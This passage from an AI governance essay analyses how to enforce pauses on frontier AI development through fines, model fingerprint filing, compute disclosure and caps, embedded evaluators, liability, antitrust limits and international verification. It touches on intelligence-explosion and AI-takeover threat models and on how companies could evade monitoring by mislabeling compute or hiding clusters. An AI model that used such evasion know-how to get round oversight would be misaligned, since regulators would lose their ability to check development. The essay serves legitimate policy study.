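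Penalties are also low. LawAI, a legal research institute, defends state laws that forbid private lawsuits and cap fines at a level unlikely to ruin a company. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If skipping one wait were worth $100 million and the chance of being caught were one half, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter it. A ban on using the model might work better because it takes away the time the company hoped to gain. With the same chance of being caught, a company facing a 180-day ban would lose 90 days on average, more than it could gain by skipping a 60-day wait.

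A company could also exploit the agreement's definitions by calling an upgrade minor, or by saying that a new model was doing safety research when its work also made training faster. Amodei accepts that AI has done routine jobs in model development for years, such as writing code to filter data, but wants to prevent models from building their successors without human understanding. With a waiting period, no one has to decide exactly when models reach that point, but someone still has to decide which research counts as improving capabilities.

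### Filing fingerprints with an auditor

Anna Wang's scheme lets an inspector check a model's age without the developer handing the model over. The developer calculates a fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the model's file and sends it to an auditor, who records the date. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single number in it gives a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the string. Later, an inspector can recalculate the fingerprint of the model that researchers are using and look up when the wait began.

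Filing a model's fingerprint is cheap, protects trade secrets and makes backdating almost impossible. But the fingerprint proves only that the model existed on a certain date. Inspectors also need access to the computers where the research runs, to check whether anyone used the model during the wait and whether the developer has models it never filed.

Even one more day of training changes a model's fingerprint, so the rule must specify which changes restart the wait. Otherwise, a company might have to wait again after every trivial repair, or it could pass off a much stronger model as an old one with small corrections.

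The penalty for a false filing depends on who receives it. A company that misleads a private auditor may only be breaching a contract, but knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

### Counting and capping computing power

Larsen and Dean want AI companies to disclose how they use their computing power, in three steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long.
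2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and sorts the jobs with a mixture of AI and human reviewers. Training stronger models, generating data for them and running experiments on algorithms all count as capabilities research.
3. It publishes the share of computing power that each kind of work uses, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

A cap would then limit the share for capabilities research. In one illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51% and the share for safety and other research from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean propose a stricter cap of 15%, which they estimate would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

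An auditor can compare the logged hours with the number of chips a company owns and the electricity it uses, so a large hidden project would be hard to conceal. Mislabeled research would be easier to hide. If a company under a 15% cap reported another 5% of its computing power as idle but used it for research, its research would go about 15% faster, based on the earlier estimate that speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. Work for customers can also feed back into research, so their disclosure separately shows how much of that work a company later trains on.

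A company could start disclosing before any law required it. Until then, a false disclosure would mainly damage its reputation, though a publicly traded company could also face lawsuits. Larsen and Dean expect that practice with voluntary disclosures would make a later law faster to write.

The cap removes the handicap only between companies of similar size. Because each company can use 15% of its chips for research, one that doubles its fleet also doubles its research allowance. A careful developer would still be slower than a much richer rival, which could buy more chips.

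Gan's allocation model suggests a milder rule that reserves a minimum share of computing power for safety research and lets companies take it from customer use. When safety research gets most of this computing power early, the chance of catastrophe is within one percentage point of the lowest Gan found with any rule that also cut capabilities research. Fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be does little harm, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. Even with this early allocation, the chance of catastrophe in the model's main scenario is 51%. Larsen and Dean's longer delay is meant to leave time for policies that Gan's model does not include.

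### Evidence of safety or limits on computing power?

Amodei favors a different kind of gate in his fifth principle for legislation, which would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. In its post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, the AI Futures Project opposes relying on such rules for now.

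Evidence-based gates cause delay only where there is danger. A developer with a good safety argument may continue, so it has a reason to invest in safety research. A cap on computing power gives careful and reckless developers the same allowance, and harmless experiments count against it as much as dangerous ones. The cap also becomes weaker as researchers find algorithms that need less computing power.

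The argument for caps is that auditors can count chip-hours, while nobody can reliably measure whether a frontier model is safe enough. Lifland expects that deciding whether to block a model will involve contested judgments because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland would still give the government the power to block models, since companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interests against their own.

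Caps seem better than evidence-based rules at present for an agreement between rivals. A company that uses 20% of its computing power under a 15% cap has clearly broken the rule, but a company with a weak safety argument can defend it for months while its rivals have to decide whether to keep their own gates. A regulator with expert staff and the authority to settle such disputes could make evidence-based rules work, and caps could give it time to develop the tests.

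Evidence-based rules also need some way to track computing power. Larsen and Dean warn that a company could apply a required safeguard on some of its computers and hide what it does on the rest.

IFP proposes combining the two approaches. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would publish risk thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, developers would have incentives to move computing power and staff from the riskiest work to serving customers, safety research and strengthening society's defenses. The plan would leave research alone until the danger appears, but it depends on someone recognizing the danger in time.

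### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators like those Anthropic has let in could check whether companies follow any of these rules. Amodei wants every frontier company to let them in. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

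On-site evaluators might notice an early use of a new model within days, instead of several generations later. In the repeated game, detection this fast greatly reduces how much developers must value the future for the agreement to hold. The evaluators can also easily talk to employees, who may know about projects missing from the logs.

However, the banking precedent also shows that regulators must act on the problems they notice. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review, published the next month, concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem until the regulator closed a plant. Amodei's outline addresses this by giving the government power to block both releases and internal use.

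Evaluators may also go easy on a company that chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

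An AI law could copy this by having an agency assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on all frontier companies. Their measurements would be harder to repeat, because a safety judgment is less clear-cut than a pollution reading. There are also few qualified evaluators, and some may hope to work for the companies they inspect.

### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to check its upgrades, even without inspectors, because it has to pay for the harm it causes. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with all AI regulations. Both think liability is needed but can't ensure safety alone.

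A well-known American test of reasonable care resembles the break-even rule. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The harm includes other people's losses, which a developer would otherwise ignore. A developer can't excuse itself just because its rivals have no gate. In 1932 Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, although most other tugs lacked them too.

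Liability is least effective at preventing the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose skipping a check creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the company has $200 billion to pay with. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $200 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $500 million on the check, even though the check would prevent twice that much in expected damage.

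The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts could award punitive damages after smaller accidents if the same carelessness might have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. In the example, the company avoids paying for $800 million of the expected damage. If its carelessness also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident, courts could make up the difference by charging an extra $8 billion each time that accident happens. This would be difficult because courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred.

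Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for risk before an accident. An insurer could charge developers with strict gates less, and unlike a credit rating agency, it loses money if it is too lenient. But insurers have almost no past losses to base prices on, and one AI failure could bankrupt an insurer by affecting many of its customers at once.

Liability also works slowly, since a lawsuit may take years and the race could be over in months. The plaintiff would have to trace the harm to a particular upgrade, perhaps one the company adopted several system generations earlier. Liability can strengthen a gate that a law already requires, but it is unlikely to restrain a close race on its own.

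### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Companies could agree faster than Congress could pass a law, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal when they publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown on September 12 (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers across the country.

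The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, but they object to what they call the "shortcut" of agreeing to do it together. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Public statements of support are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. But companies that signed one could not rely on safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and only Congress could make an exception.

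Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. Both can be right, because sharing safety methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on how fast to improve products.

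Regulators could also publish guidance on which agreements they are unlikely to challenge, but that would not stop customers from suing. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. A conditional pause carries more risk, because a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same might look like an invitation to collude.

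### Agreements between countries

In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Even a binding version would leave out Chinese developers.

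IFP thinks the United States could enforce a domestic rule today by threatening legal action. An agreement with China is harder to enforce because neither government can rely on the other's courts. Each would need to know where the other's large data centers are and what kind of work they do. To enforce a waiting period, each government would also need to know when a model finished training and whether researchers had used it since.

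Several technologies could help check whether developers were keeping an agreement. Devices that measure a data center's power use could indicate whether it was training a model or serving customers. A trusted AI inspector could examine secret records, report only whether a breach had occurred, and then have its memory wiped. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of jobs to check that they matched what was declared. If 1% of jobs broke the agreement, 300 reruns would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many jobs there were.

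Sampling can't detect anything in an undeclared data center, so intelligence agencies would have to look for hidden ones. None of the verification technologies is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. Without these technologies, an agreement made now would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a draft treaty that would allow that kind of intrusion. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. Governments would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. An unmonitored cluster just below that limit would need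 about five years to complete a banned run. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify.

The proposal would replace developers' gates with a halt for everyone, so caution would no longer be a handicap for countries that joined and complied. But better algorithms could weaken the limits, and governments do not yet have the political will to adopt those limits, according to the proposal itself.

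Deterrence does not need a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that countries will sabotage any rival that rushes to dominate AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centers. The threat lowers the payoff from cheating. In the repeated game, if successful sabotage cuts a cheater's payoff from 5 to 1, cheating is worse than mutual restraint when sabotage succeeds more than half the time.

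The threat of sabotage works only if countries can detect a rival's attempt to gain dominance early. They might miss a self-improvement loop that advances through better software on ordinary-looking computers, or mistake a rival's safety research for an attempt to get ahead. A careful developer's data center would be as exposed to attack as a careless one's. Sabotage could also start a war, so threatening it is a dangerous way to enforce a waiting period.

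Actual diplomacy has achieved much less. The United States and China have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Either government could use it to warn the other about an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

### Incumbents, lost benefits and outsiders

A common rule can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

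The suspicion is reasonable, since a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's position. The leader's self-interest is a good reason to let someone else write the definitions, though it doesn't make the rule wrong. Parekh notes that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Small companies would therefore avoid compliance costs until they started to catch up, which is when the rules would help the leaders most.

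Slower progress also delays benefits. IFP mentions economic growth and new cures, and patients who die during a delay would miss those cures. Some of this loss is avoidable. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the computing power available to customers more than doubles, so people could make more use of existing AI while they waited for better models. Whether the remaining loss is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is if progress continues at full speed, and estimates of that differ enormously.

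Rivals outside the agreement are the hardest problem for a careful country. IFP estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by about eight months, while the low end of the AI Futures Project's range is four months. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would probably fit within an eight-month lead but could use up a four-month one. A computing cap that delayed American developers by a year would use up either lead unless China slowed down too, which it might if it had fewer American advances to copy.

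Tighter export controls on chips could extend the American lead, and Amodei supports three bills for that purpose, but the controls might also make China less willing to negotiate. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. That would outlast any American lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei puts more weight on what American companies can do within the lead they have.
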